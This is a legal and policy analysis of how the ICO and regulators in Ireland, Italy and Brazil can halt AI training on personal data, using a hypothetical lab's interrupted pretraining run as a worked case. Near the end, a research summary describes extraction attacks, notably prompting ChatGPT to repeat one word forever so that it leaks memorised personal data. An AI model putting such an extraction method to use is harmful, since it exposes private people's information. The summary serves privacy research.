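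The third test has become more important since the Upper Tribunal's ruling in Clearview's case. The tribunal held that a company can monitor people by collecting and sorting data automatically, even if no human looks at it. It compared this to a hotel that leaves a camera recording in its lobby. The hotel is monitoring people even if nobody watches the footage, because it records the footage so that someone can watch it later.

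Scraping the web for AI training resembles this in that it is automatic and continuous and collects a great deal about how people behave. But the Upper Tribunal also required that the data be collected with a view to using techniques that could profile individuals. Clearview sorts its data by face so that clients can learn about a particular person, while an AI developer mixes Hannah's data with everyone else's to teach a model language and usually has no interest in her. Pretraining on scraped text therefore probably fails the test. A chatbot that builds up a memory of each user comes much closer to meeting it. The Court of Appeal may also narrow the definition.

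The ICO might therefore have no power over an American laboratory that trains a model on scraped data, without any help from its London office, and keeps the model for internal use. The laboratory would not be offering the model to anyone in the UK, and it would probably not be monitoring anyone, even if the data included millions of British people. To establish its power over the training, the ICO could try to show that the laboratory used the same data, or the model itself, to build a product that it sold in the UK.

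If the Upper Tribunal was right, working for a foreign government would not put a laboratory outside the law's scope either. A laboratory that sold its model to the American military, for example, would still be a private company selling a service.

### Enforcing an order abroad

A foreign company may ignore an ICO order even when the ICO has jurisdiction over it. Whether the company obeys depends largely on whether the ICO can collect a fine if it doesn't.

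Collecting a penalty is fairly simple if the company has assets in the UK. Once all appeals are over, the ICO can ask a court to enforce the penalty like any other court order, and then seek payment from the company's property and bank accounts. A parent company generally can't avoid this by putting everything in a British subsidiary's name. If only the parent was fined, the ICO couldn't take the subsidiary's own money, but it could pursue the parent's shares in the subsidiary and any money the subsidiary owes the parent, because those belong to the parent.

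Clearview has nothing in the UK to seize, so the ICO would have to ask an American court for help, and American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines and regulatory penalties. They are more willing to enforce foreign judgments that award compensation to a private person. Hannah might have a better chance of collecting damages from a company like Clearview than the ICO has of collecting its fine, provided the American court accepted that the British court had been entitled to hear her case.

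The ICO can't cut the company off from the UK either. It can give an enforcement notice only to an organisation that has broken the rules, so it couldn't order internet providers to block a scraper's connections. Clearview had resisted similar orders in other countries before it received the British one, according to The Independent's *Facial recognition firm may resist order to delete data of UK residents*.

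Still, an order that the ICO can't enforce may have some effect. Broersma pointed out in *Clearview AI Fined £7.5m Over Facial Recognition Data* that orders from the UK and other countries strictly limit where Clearview can sell its service. A British police force that bought the service would have to answer to the ICO for its own use of the data, and the ICO can enforce orders against a police force.

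Clearview has also behaved as if the order matters. It could have ignored the ICO, but it has spent years contesting the order and sent three barristers to the Court of Appeal (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). It may want to return to the UK one day, or it may worry that a final ruling would put off customers elsewhere.

The big American laboratories have far more to lose in Britain than Clearview does, including paying customers, offices and researchers, so they would probably obey a final order whether or not an American court would enforce it. A laboratory determined to use the data could move the training abroad, but that would not help if it still met one of the tests in Article 3. To put itself in Clearview's position, it would have to close its London office and turn away its British users.

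## Orders and court actions in Ireland, Italy and Brazil

Regulators in three other countries have gone further than the ICO. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for four weeks. In July 2024 Brazil's regulator ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' data. A month later the Irish regulator took X to court over the training of Grok. Ireland and Italy apply the EU's GDPR, the source of the UK GDPR, and Brazil modelled its law on it. All three companies complied, but there is no sign that this delayed the release of any new model.

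### Ireland takes X to court

X started using its European users' public posts to train Grok on 7 May 2024. On 8 August the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop it, relying on section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018. The Law Society of Ireland's *X halts data processing for AI model* (2024) explains that this section is for cases where the DPC sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The court can then suspend, restrict or ban the processing. In Britain the ICO can issue an urgent notice itself, and the company has to go to court to challenge it. Under section 134 the DPC has to persuade a judge first, but if it succeeds it gets a court order, and disobeying that order is contempt of court.

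According to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), X agreed the same day to suspend its use of the posts, so the judge did not have to decide. X gave the court an undertaking, a formal promise that a court can enforce like an order. On 4 September X made the undertaking permanent and the court struck out the case, as the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced. Nobody ruled on whether the training had been lawful.

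The undertaking covers public posts by users in the EU and the wider European Economic Area that X processed for Grok between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) shows that these dates refer to when the alleged processing took place. The undertaking would therefore cover a 2015 post that X used in June 2024, but not a post that X first used in September. It does not cover British users' posts.

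X had told the court that it might be unable to offer its network in Europe if the DPC won, according to Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data*. It then permanently gave up three months' worth of data and continued to operate. The DPC may have asked for more than X conceded, so X's warning was not necessarily false, but regulators should treat such warnings with caution.

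Grok's releases did not visibly slow. xAI released Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after the first undertaking, and Grok 3 in February 2025. Elon Musk had wanted Grok 3 by the end of 2024. xAI was still building the huge data centre used to train it that year, which is a more likely cause of the delay than the loss of some European posts. The undertaking concerned the posts, so it did not stop xAI from offering a model already trained on them.

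The undertaking did not end the practice. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, which suggests the undertaking had not settled the matter.

### Meta resumes in the EU

Meta's EU pause, which began at the DPC's request in June 2024, lasted just under 50 weeks. During the pause, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI training, so that regulators across the EU would take a similar approach. In the opinion, adopted in December 2024, the Board accepted that developers could rely on legitimate interests if they passed much the same three-part test that the ICO applies.

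Meta announced in April 2025 that it would start training on 27 May. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists what Meta had changed: clearer notices, better ways to object, software that removes identifying details from the data, and filters on the model's output. The article concludes that the new conditions "bore little resemblance" to the original proposal. This is too generous, because Meta still planned to train on adults' public posts, on the ground of legitimate interests, unless they objected. But the technical safeguards are an improvement, particularly for Hannah, since software that removed her surname from Tom's post would make it harder for a model to connect her with chemotherapy.

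The DPC let Meta go ahead but asked for a report in October on how well the safeguards were working, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025).

In the last weeks before training began, a consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia also tried to stop Meta. On 12 May it applied to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction (heise online's *Urgent decision*). The court refused on 23 May. In a preliminary review, it found no breach of the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms (Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision*).

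The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training and no other equally effective way to pursue it. Users had made the posts public themselves, and they could object or make their posts private. The association also argued that Meta was combining users' Facebook and Instagram data without consent, which the Digital Markets Act forbids. The court thought this rule was about combining data on the same person, and that Meta did not do this by putting material from both networks into one training set.

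The court's treatment of sensitive data matters most for cases like Tom's post. The court relied on the search engine ruling *GC and Others* to hold that the ban on processing such data about third parties did not apply until the person concerned asked for its removal. On that reading, Hannah would have to find out about Tom's post and complain before Article 9 gave her any protection. The rule would therefore do little for people who don't know that a company has their data.

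The law firm Freshfields (2025) thought the court had dismissed the case "convincingly". But the court had 11 days to decide and looked at the law only in outline, so the decision is weak authority even in Germany, and it does not bind British courts. It is still one of the few judgments anywhere on whether a company may train AI on its users' posts.

Hamburg's data-protection commissioner also planned to ban Meta from training AI on the personal data of people in Germany for at least three months, and gave the company until 26 May to respond, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Normally only the DPC can act against Meta, because the company's main EU establishment is in Ireland, but Article 66 of the GDPR lets other regulators take provisional measures in an emergency. The commissioner dropped the plan after the Cologne ruling, and Meta began training on schedule.

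### Italy's order against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT leaked some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data-protection regulator, signed an urgent order limiting OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy. The rest of the board approved it on 8 April.

The president used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which allows a regulator to limit or ban processing, temporarily or permanently. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Garante gives its reasons in its later decision to fine the company, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). They included ChatGPT's false statements about people and the lack of any age check on a service meant for people over 13. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal ground for collecting personal data on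 a massive scale to train its models.

The order banned processing but did not mention ChatGPT's availability. ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing it, so OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. Removing Italians' data from its training sets would have been far harder, and there is no evidence that OpenAI tried.

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, held a video call with the board on 5 April and then asked it to lift the order. On 11 April the Garante set out its terms in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). To resume, OpenAI had to meet seven conditions by 30 April, which come down to these:

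- publish a notice explaining the training to everyone whose data it had used, including people who had never used ChatGPT
- give users and non-users a way to object
- let people have false statements about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their chats, and choose consent or legitimate interests
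- show the notice to all users in Italy and ask their age before letting them back in.

OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age checks by 31 May.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. OpenAI had made its privacy policy and opt-out form easier to find and added a form for Europeans who did not want it to train on their data (IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*).

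These conditions were good for people like Hannah. An Italian in her position could object without an account, and the media campaign had to tell people that OpenAI had probably collected their data and that they could ask to have it erased. But the conditions did not require OpenAI to delete its training data, retrain a model or stop training new ones. The condition about legal grounds covered only users' chats. The Garante left its most serious allegation, about the mass collection of data from elsewhere, to the investigation.

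### The fine and the court in Rome

The Garante ended its investigation on 2 November 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had begun training without identifying a legal ground, had not given proper notice, had no age checks and had not reported the leak to the Garante. OpenAI had also not carried out the media campaign as ordered, so the Garante told it to run a new one for six months.

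OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. The court accepted the first of OpenAI's ten arguments and did not rule on the other nine, so it did not clear OpenAI of any of the breaches (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

The winning argument was about which regulator was in charge. The regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland at that point.

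The Garante replied that it had sent Ireland the continuing breach and kept only those that had ended. It cited a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion on companies that move during a case, which says the question arises "mainly" with continuing breaches. The court answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". It also thought that a regulator's competence should not depend on first classifying the breach.

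*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, argues that the Irish regulator may have no power over breaches that ended before OpenAI had any connection to Ireland. If so, no regulator can punish them. A company with no EU office could break the law, wait for national regulators to investigate, and avoid a fine by opening an office shortly before they imposed it. The objection is strong, and the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to deal with it. In March the Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal.

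The ruling does much less to weaken orders like the one of March 2023. The Garante issued that order when no other regulator was in charge, and the court did not annul it. The court also mentioned the emergency measures that any EU regulator can take under Article 66. OpenAI's argument would not work against the ICO, because Britain has left the EU's system of lead regulators and a company cannot avoid a British case by opening an office in Dublin.

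### What happened to Italian programmers

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, used the block to study what happens when a country suddenly loses an AI service. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, records the time of every action in public projects. Kreitmeir and Raschky used these records to compare the change in activity in Italy after the block with the change in neighbouring countries over the same days.

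In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) analysed data on over 8,000 users. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of some software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%, for two working days. This is the source of the claim that the block halved Italian programmers' output. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and users who listed no organisation were unaffected.

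The finding did not hold up well. In June 2024 they replaced the paper with a larger study of over 36,000 users, which compared four working days before the block with four after it and left out the Easter holiday. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, actually seemed to do better without ChatGPT:

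| | Usual level | Change after the block |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced: chance of productive activity on a given day | 23.4% | Up 1.9 points |
| Less experienced: measure of proposed code changes that project owners accepted | 2.6% | Up 1.2 points |
| Experienced: chance of closing an issue, such as a bug report | 2.0% | Down 0.8 points |

Only the second of these results remained clearly significant after they corrected for testing many outcomes at once. They suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing beginners down, but admit that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

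*Beyond Code* (2025) found the opposite, an 8.7% fall in Italian users' productivity in the first week. The two studies measured output differently and over a very short period, so it is hard to say whether the block helped or harmed programmers on balance. It evidently did no great damage, but a similar block today would probably do more harm because programmers now rely on AI much more heavily.

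Many Italians also got round the restriction. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's relative scale. Over the week, they averaged 21 points above the expected level. The number of people using hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9%, while ordinary use of Tor barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated these effects by comparing Italy with the rest of the EU. They note that many employers forbid such tools, so people may have used them mostly at home.

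All of this concerns a ban on using a finished product. If a regulator instead stopped a company from training on certain data, the company's customers would have no block to bypass, and they would lose nothing until the company failed to release something it would otherwise have built.

### Brazil's order against Meta

Meta's new privacy policy took effect in Brazil on 26 June 2024, the date it had planned for Europe before the pause. Six days later the Brazilian data-protection authority, the ANPD, suspended the part of the policy on training generative AI. According to the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024), the ANPD also ordered Meta to stop processing personal data for that purpose in all its products, expressly including data about people who did not use them.

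This was a preventive measure, which the ANPD can impose during an investigation. The ANPD had found signs that Meta lacked a suitable legal ground, told users too little, made it too hard to object and would use children's data without enough protection. Data Privacy Brasil's *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024) praised the order as consistent with Brazilian law.

The fine for disobedience was 50,000 reais a day, then about $9,000. Meta earns that in roughly two seconds, so the fine can't have persuaded it to comply. The ANPD also required Meta to prove compliance by submitting the amended policy and a declaration that the processing had stopped, signed by its data protection officer, an executive or a legal representative. An executive is likely to take more care over a signed statement to a regulator than over a fine of that size.

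Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the regulator upheld the order but gave Meta more time to prove compliance (Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*). A week later Meta switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil, although the order did not require this.

The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after 59 days, when Meta agreed to a compliance plan. Meta promised to notify users by email and in its apps, give users and non-users a simpler objection form, and exclude data from under-18s' accounts while the ANPD considered the question. Meta could then train on adults' public posts without their consent, much as it was about to do in Britain.

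### Orders compared with requests

| | X in Ireland | OpenAI in Italy | Meta in Brazil | Meta in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Court application, settled by an undertaking | Emergency order | Preventive order with a daily fine | Request |
| Speed | Three months after training on the posts began; X agreed the day the DPC applied | Ten days after the leak, four months after ChatGPT's launch | Six days after the policy took effect | 12 days before training could start |
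| Duration | Permanent, for the posts covered | 29 days | 59 days | 91 days |
| What stopped | Use of posts processed from 7 May to 1 August 2024 | ChatGPT in Italy | Training on Brazilians' data; Meta also withdrew AI tools | Planned training on UK posts |
| What continued | X, Grok and training on other data | ChatGPT elsewhere | Training on other countries' posts | Training on other countries' posts |
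| What changed | X gave up those posts | Notices, an age gate, and objection and correction forms, also for non-users | Notices, a simpler form, also for non-users, and limits on minors' data | New notices and a simpler form |

The binding orders in Italy and Brazil stopped processing for less time than Meta's pause in the UK, which followed a request, and for far less time than the requested pauses by Meta in the EU and LinkedIn in the UK. A company whose product is offline wants to settle quickly, and the regulator has little reason to keep the order in place once its demands are met. Companies that pause by agreement can choose when to resume.

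Orders are more useful against a company that does not want to stop. X had used the posts for three months and gave them up only when the DPC went to court. OpenAI was already serving Italian customers and had no plan to leave. Meta, by contrast, had not started in Britain and was pausing in the EU anyway. LinkedIn is the main counterexample. It apparently suspended training already under way because the ICO asked, though it had little to lose by doing so.

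DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, is another difficult case for supporters of orders. The Garante banned it from processing Italians' data in January 2025. More than a year later the ban was still in force, and the Cross-Border Data Forum describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market for failing to engage with the law. Yet in Britain, where it was still doing business, DeepSeek was among the ten developers that had made or promised changes by October 2026 under the ICO's informal supervision.

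Orders did produce firmer and more public terms. Anyone can read the Garante's nine requirements and their deadlines, while the ICO refuses to release its letters to Meta. The Garante and the ANPD each made the company concerned prove that it had complied. Both also secured measures for people without accounts, whereas the changes Meta announced in Britain were for its own users.

But the orders did not provide the legal clarity that campaigners most wanted from the ICO. X's case and Meta's case in Brazil both ended in agreements, and the court in Rome never considered whether OpenAI's training was lawful. The Cologne court did examine Meta's training, but a consumer group, not a regulator, brought that case, and Meta won.

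Companies may also comply with requests partly because regulators have issued orders. When the ICO wrote to Meta in 2024, every large AI company knew that Italy had forced ChatGPT offline the year before. The ICO has benefited from other regulators' willingness to use their powers, and companies may cooperate less if they conclude that the ICO will never use its own.

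## What a stop-processing order would do to frontier training

None of the orders so far has visibly interrupted the training of a frontier model, so this section uses a hypothetical case. Larkfield is an American laboratory that sells a chatbot and owns a social network. Staff in its London office help choose its training data, which brings the training within the UK GDPR. On 20 January 2027, Larkfield starts a 100-day pretraining run in Texas on 20 trillion tokens. In February, it lets some customers try an early version of the model, and the model reveals British patients' names with their diagnoses.

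On 1 March, day 40 of the run, the ICO issues an urgent order that bars Larkfield for three months from using UK residents' personal data to train the model. Larkfield has 24 hours to comply, and the High Court refuses to remove the order's urgent status.

### The first day

Larkfield can stop training without losing its work, because training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's internal numbers from which training can restart. Engineers can halt the run, change the data and carry on. If the run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each and costs $480 million in total, each idle day costs $4.8 million. A week's interruption would cost about $34 million, which is expensive but affordable.

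The ICO has banned one use of the data. If it had banned all processing, Larkfield could not lawfully have searched its data set for British patients' records to remove them, because searching is also processing.

It is less clear which data the order covers. Read narrowly, it covers data that Larkfield knows to be about UK residents, chiefly the posts and chats of its British account holders; read broadly, it covers every mention of a living UK resident in the training data. The broad reading is closer to the order's wording and to the ICO's *Tackling misconceptions*, which applies the law to "incidental" processing, including of special category data.

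### What must stop and what may go on

The narrow reading barely affects scraped web pages, because Larkfield has no list of which ones concern UK residents. On the broad reading, Larkfield has to remove Tom's post about Hannah, along with local news reports, school sports results and companies' staff pages. It can keep pages about the dead, since data protection law covers only the living, but a filter can't always separate them from pages about living people.

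**User data** is the easiest material to remove, because an account usually has a country attached. Larkfield could drop its UK users' posts and chats within the 24 hours. On the broad reading, it would also have to look for mentions of British people in what its other users write.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) that several companies had planned to train on data their agents extracted from users' private messages. They have now promised not to. The DPC considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because the people who write to an agent's user are unlikely to know about the agent. The DPC acts for the EU, so it is unclear whether the promises also protect British users.

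**Licensed data.** A contract with a publisher settles copyright issues but not data protection issues, and a newspaper archive names people on almost every page. But Larkfield at least knows what it has bought, so it could keep the chemistry textbooks and exclude the newspapers from training.

Code contains programmers' names and email addresses, mostly in comments, and sometimes passwords. Larkfield can remove most of these without changing what a program does, so it could keep training on nearly all of its code.

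Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Some of it contains no personal data, such as a set of algebra problems about invented people. But if Larkfield used an older model to rewrite Tom's post in better English, the result would still contain Hannah's personal data, because it would describe her chemotherapy.

Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, is a good test of how far synthetic text can replace the web. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin et al., 2024) describes a training mix that was about 40% synthetic. Phi-4 scored 80% on a test of competition mathematics, against 75% for GPT-4o, its teacher model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Phi-4 scored 3% and GPT-4o 39%. Part of that gap comes from Phi-4's smaller size, but synthetic text seems much better at teaching reasoning than facts. GPT-4o had also learned from the web,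 so Phi-4 depended indirectly on scraped data.

**Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.** The model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The problems rarely involve personal data, so the order would leave this stage alone on either reading. This is a large exception. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this kind of training, with no human-written solutions to imitate, raised a model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The order could still affect training on users' ratings of answers, because the ratings and the conversations they come from can be personal data.

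**Automated AI research.** Laboratories increasingly use AI agents to write training code, run small experiments and look for better methods. Little of this involves UK residents' personal data unless the experiments use the disputed data set. Larkfield could move its idle chips to this work, so a short halt in pretraining might let some of its research happen sooner.

### Half a per cent or half the data

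The difference between the two readings is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose Larkfield's data divides as in the table, UK users wrote a tenth of its posts and chats, and 60% of its web text is on pages naming someone who may be alive. The 60% figure is a guess, and it affects the result more than any other.

| Source | Tokens in the run | Removed if UK users' posts and chats go | Removed if every page naming a person goes |
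|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 12 trillion | 0 | 7.2 trillion |
| Licensed books, news and papers | 2 trillion | 0 | 1.8 trillion |
| Posts and chats | 1 trillion | 0.1 trillion | 0.4 trillion |
| Code, with names stripped out | 3 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic text | 2 trillion | 0 | 0.2 trillion |
| Total | 20 trillion | 0.1 trillion (0.5%) | 9.6 trillion (48%) |

The last column would come to 36% of the data if only 40% of the web text were on such pages, and to 60% if 80% were.

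The order protects only UK residents, but Larkfield would also remove pages about people in Canada or Kenya because, like Clearview, it would not know who lives in the UK. It could keep pages about foreign politicians and footballers, but it would have to guess where most private individuals live.

The narrow order would make almost no difference to the model. Larkfield could replace half a per cent of its data with other text, as Meta presumably did during its pause.

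The broad order would leave 10.4 trillion tokens, which would be enough if Larkfield trained on them twice. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that, for models of up to 9 billion parameters, training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on new text.

It could not replace the content in that way. It would lose nearly all its news, recent politics, sport, law reports and product reviews, and much ordinary conversation. It could keep scientific papers if it removed the authors' names and the acknowledgements.

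Larkfield could not be sure of obeying the broad order even then. At 1,000 tokens a page, its web text comes to 12 billion pages, of which 7.2 billion name someone. A filter that missed 1% of those would leave 72 million. If one in fifty concerned a UK resident, Larkfield would still be training on about 1.4 million pages that the order forbids. Replacing names with random ones would help, but a phrase like "the head teacher of our village school" identifies someone without naming her. The only sure way to comply is to stop training on scraped text, so the broad order comes close to a ban on web-scale pretraining.

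The ICO could also make an intermediate order, telling Larkfield to remove passages that connect a named person with an illness and to test the model until it stops repeating them. This would deal with what the customers found, and it fits the rule that an order must remedy the failure. It would remove very little text and delay Larkfield by perhaps a few days. An order would seriously affect the run only if it covered ordinary mentions of ordinary people, which would go far beyond the harm that prompted it.

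### Models trained on restricted data

No one seems to have tested the broad order in published work by training a large model on text that contains nothing about living people. The closest studies leave out data for other reasons, mostly to respect copyright holders' wishes.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured what a model loses when its developer leaves out websites that have opted out of AI crawling. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without those sites. They also took models trained only on permitted text and added the excluded text later. The restriction made almost no difference to general knowledge, but leaving out the major publishers made the models worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

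The Swiss Apertus project applied similar rules to much larger models. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developers removed sites that had opted out, including pages from before the opt-out, which cut the English text by about 8%. They replaced email addresses and some other identifiers with placeholders. They also did not train the models to predict a small share of the tokens, which makes it harder for the models to reproduce long passages word for word.

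The larger Apertus model averaged 67.5% on a set of general language tests, compared with 67.3% for the Llama 3.1 model of the same size. It was weaker at mathematics and coding. Its restricted data is probably not the main reason, because its developers had not yet trained it with the reinforcement learning that other developers use for those skills.

Another project, *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal and colleagues, 2025), trained two 7-billion-parameter models using only text in the public domain or under an open licence. The models performed about as well as the first two generations of Llama at that size. They did worse on some tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because few people publish their blogs under an open licence.

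These results are encouraging for developers who want to respect opt-outs and copyright, but they are little evidence that a model can be trained without personal data. Apertus's filter would have kept Tom's post, which contains a name and an illness but no email address. The Common Pile includes the record of UK parliamentary debates, which is freely available and names many living British people.

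Differential privacy comes closer to what the ICO wants. The developer keeps the personal data but adds random noise during training, so that no single passage has much effect on the finished model. Google used it for VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, and found no detectable memorisation. But by Google's comparison, VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The protection also applies to each passage separately, so it is weaker for someone who appears in hundreds of them. The ICO expects such techniques to mature and perhaps to give people more privacy without making AI systems less useful, according to the statement in Privacy Laws & Business. VaultGemma's performance suggests that a regulator who required differential privacy of a frontier developer now would have to accept a much weaker model.

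Apertus is the best evidence of how much of this would hold for a frontier model, but it was trained with far less compute than a frontier run uses now. A standard estimate (six operations per parameter per token) puts the training compute for its larger version at about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 in 2024.

Results from the small models probably understate how much factual knowledge a frontier model would lose. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can store few rare facts, so it loses little when they are missing from its training data. An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023), found that a model is much more likely to answer a factual question correctly if many documents in its training data are relevant to it. Larger models did better on the rarer facts, so a frontier model has more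 of this knowledge to lose. A frontier model also needs so much text that Larkfield would have to train on the remaining text more than once, and nobody has published a test of that at frontier scale.

The results for reasoning probably carry over better, because the order would not cover most of the material that teaches mathematics and programming. A model can also look up some of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters and found no loss in unrelated abilities. The models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt. A chatbot with a search engine could likewise fetch this morning's news, although that is also processing.

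A frontier model trained under the broad order would probably be noticeably worse at answering questions about the present-day world from memory, but perhaps not much worse at writing software. This is a guess based on small models, and losing so much ordinary conversation might do damage that no benchmark has measured.

### Whether the model itself contains personal data

Larkfield also has to decide what to do with its checkpoint. The model has already trained for 40 days on a dataset that included British patients' personal data. If the model's weights contain that personal data, further training arguably processes it, even if Larkfield has cleaned the remaining training data.

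Hamburg's data-protection commissioner took the view most favourable to developers. In a discussion paper of July 2024, the commissioner argued that a language model stores fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, none of which refers to an identifiable person, and that extracting personal data would usually take disproportionate effort. On this view, people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model, and unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful. Larkfield could therefore clean the remaining data and continue from its checkpoint.

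The European Data Protection Board disagreed five months later, saying in Opinion 28/2024 that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting the data, or of obtaining it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. The regulator must consider all the means of getting the data that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

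The ICO's stated position has been close to the Board's. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO looks at individuals rights in GenAI*, the regulator explained in 2024 that models retain imprints of the data they learned from. Osborne Clarke's *ICO updates its views on using personal data in generative AI* (2025) reports that in December 2024 the ICO put the burden of proof on developers, who may not treat a model as anonymous unless they can demonstrate that nobody can identify individuals from it. The article adds that the ICO wants developers to be able to find a particular person's data at every stage, even inside the model, but developers cannot reliably do that.

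In October 2026 the ICO published a further position on whether foundation models can contain personal data. Stan reported the publication but did not describe its content. The ICO's warning the same day about extracted training data would be hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view, but it does not establish which test the ICO now applies.

The evidence on extraction goes back several years:

- Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered 604 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Of these, 46 contained the names of private individuals and 32 contained contact details.
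- Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word for ever. It eventually began to produce training data instead. For about $200 they extracted more than 10,000 passages, and about 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.
- Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models memorise more as they get larger, and that they are likelier to memorise text that appears many times in the data.

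The ChatGPT attack is difficult to reconcile with Hamburg's claim about disproportionate effort. OpenAI blocked the attack, but only after researchers told it what to block. Hamburg's position is stronger for someone like Hannah, because the attackers got whatever the model produced and could not reliably request a chosen person's data. A model is also unlikely to be able to repeat a post that appeared only once on the web. The Board sensibly concludes that the answer depends on the model, but this leaves developers without a rule they can apply in advance.

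Apertus's developers warn that their model may contain personal data. They advise users to download an updated output filter every six months so that the filter reflects people's deletion requests.

Courts have given different answers to a similar question in copyright cases. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images' claim against Stability AI that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies of the photographs it was trained on. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and so contained copies of them. Neither ruling decides the point for personal data, because a model might contain information about a person without containing a copy of any text.

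Larkfield has an unusually weak case, because its customers obtained patients' details by asking ordinary questions. It also can't easily return to an earlier checkpoint without the patients' records, because developers normally mix their data thoroughly and the records were probably spread through the run from the first day. If the ICO insisted that the model contained the data, Larkfield might have to start again, losing 40 days and $192 million. That decision could cost it more than removing half its remaining data.

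### Deleting a finished model

If the order had come in May, after the run had ended, a ban on further training would have achieved nothing, and the ICO would have had to consider whether Larkfield could keep the model.

If the model contains personal data, storing and running it are both processing. The ICO could ban them on the same terms as any other processing, or order Larkfield to erase the model. If the model contains no personal data, the ICO's position is much weaker. It could argue that deletion removes the benefit of unlawful training, but an enforcement notice has to remedy the failure, and deleting an anonymous model would not protect anyone's data.

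The European Data Protection Board accepts in its opinion that EU regulators can order the erasure of a model if erasing part of the data set is not possible and the order is proportionate. If a developer has made the model truly anonymous, the Board thinks that earlier unlawful training should not affect its later use. The opinion does not bind the ICO.

American regulators have more experience of such orders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has made companies delete algorithms as well as the data behind them:

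| Company | Year | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo storage app | 2021 | Facial recognition models developed with users' photographs |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app collected from children |
| Rite Aid, a chain of pharmacies | 2023 | Facial recognition images, and algorithms developed from them |

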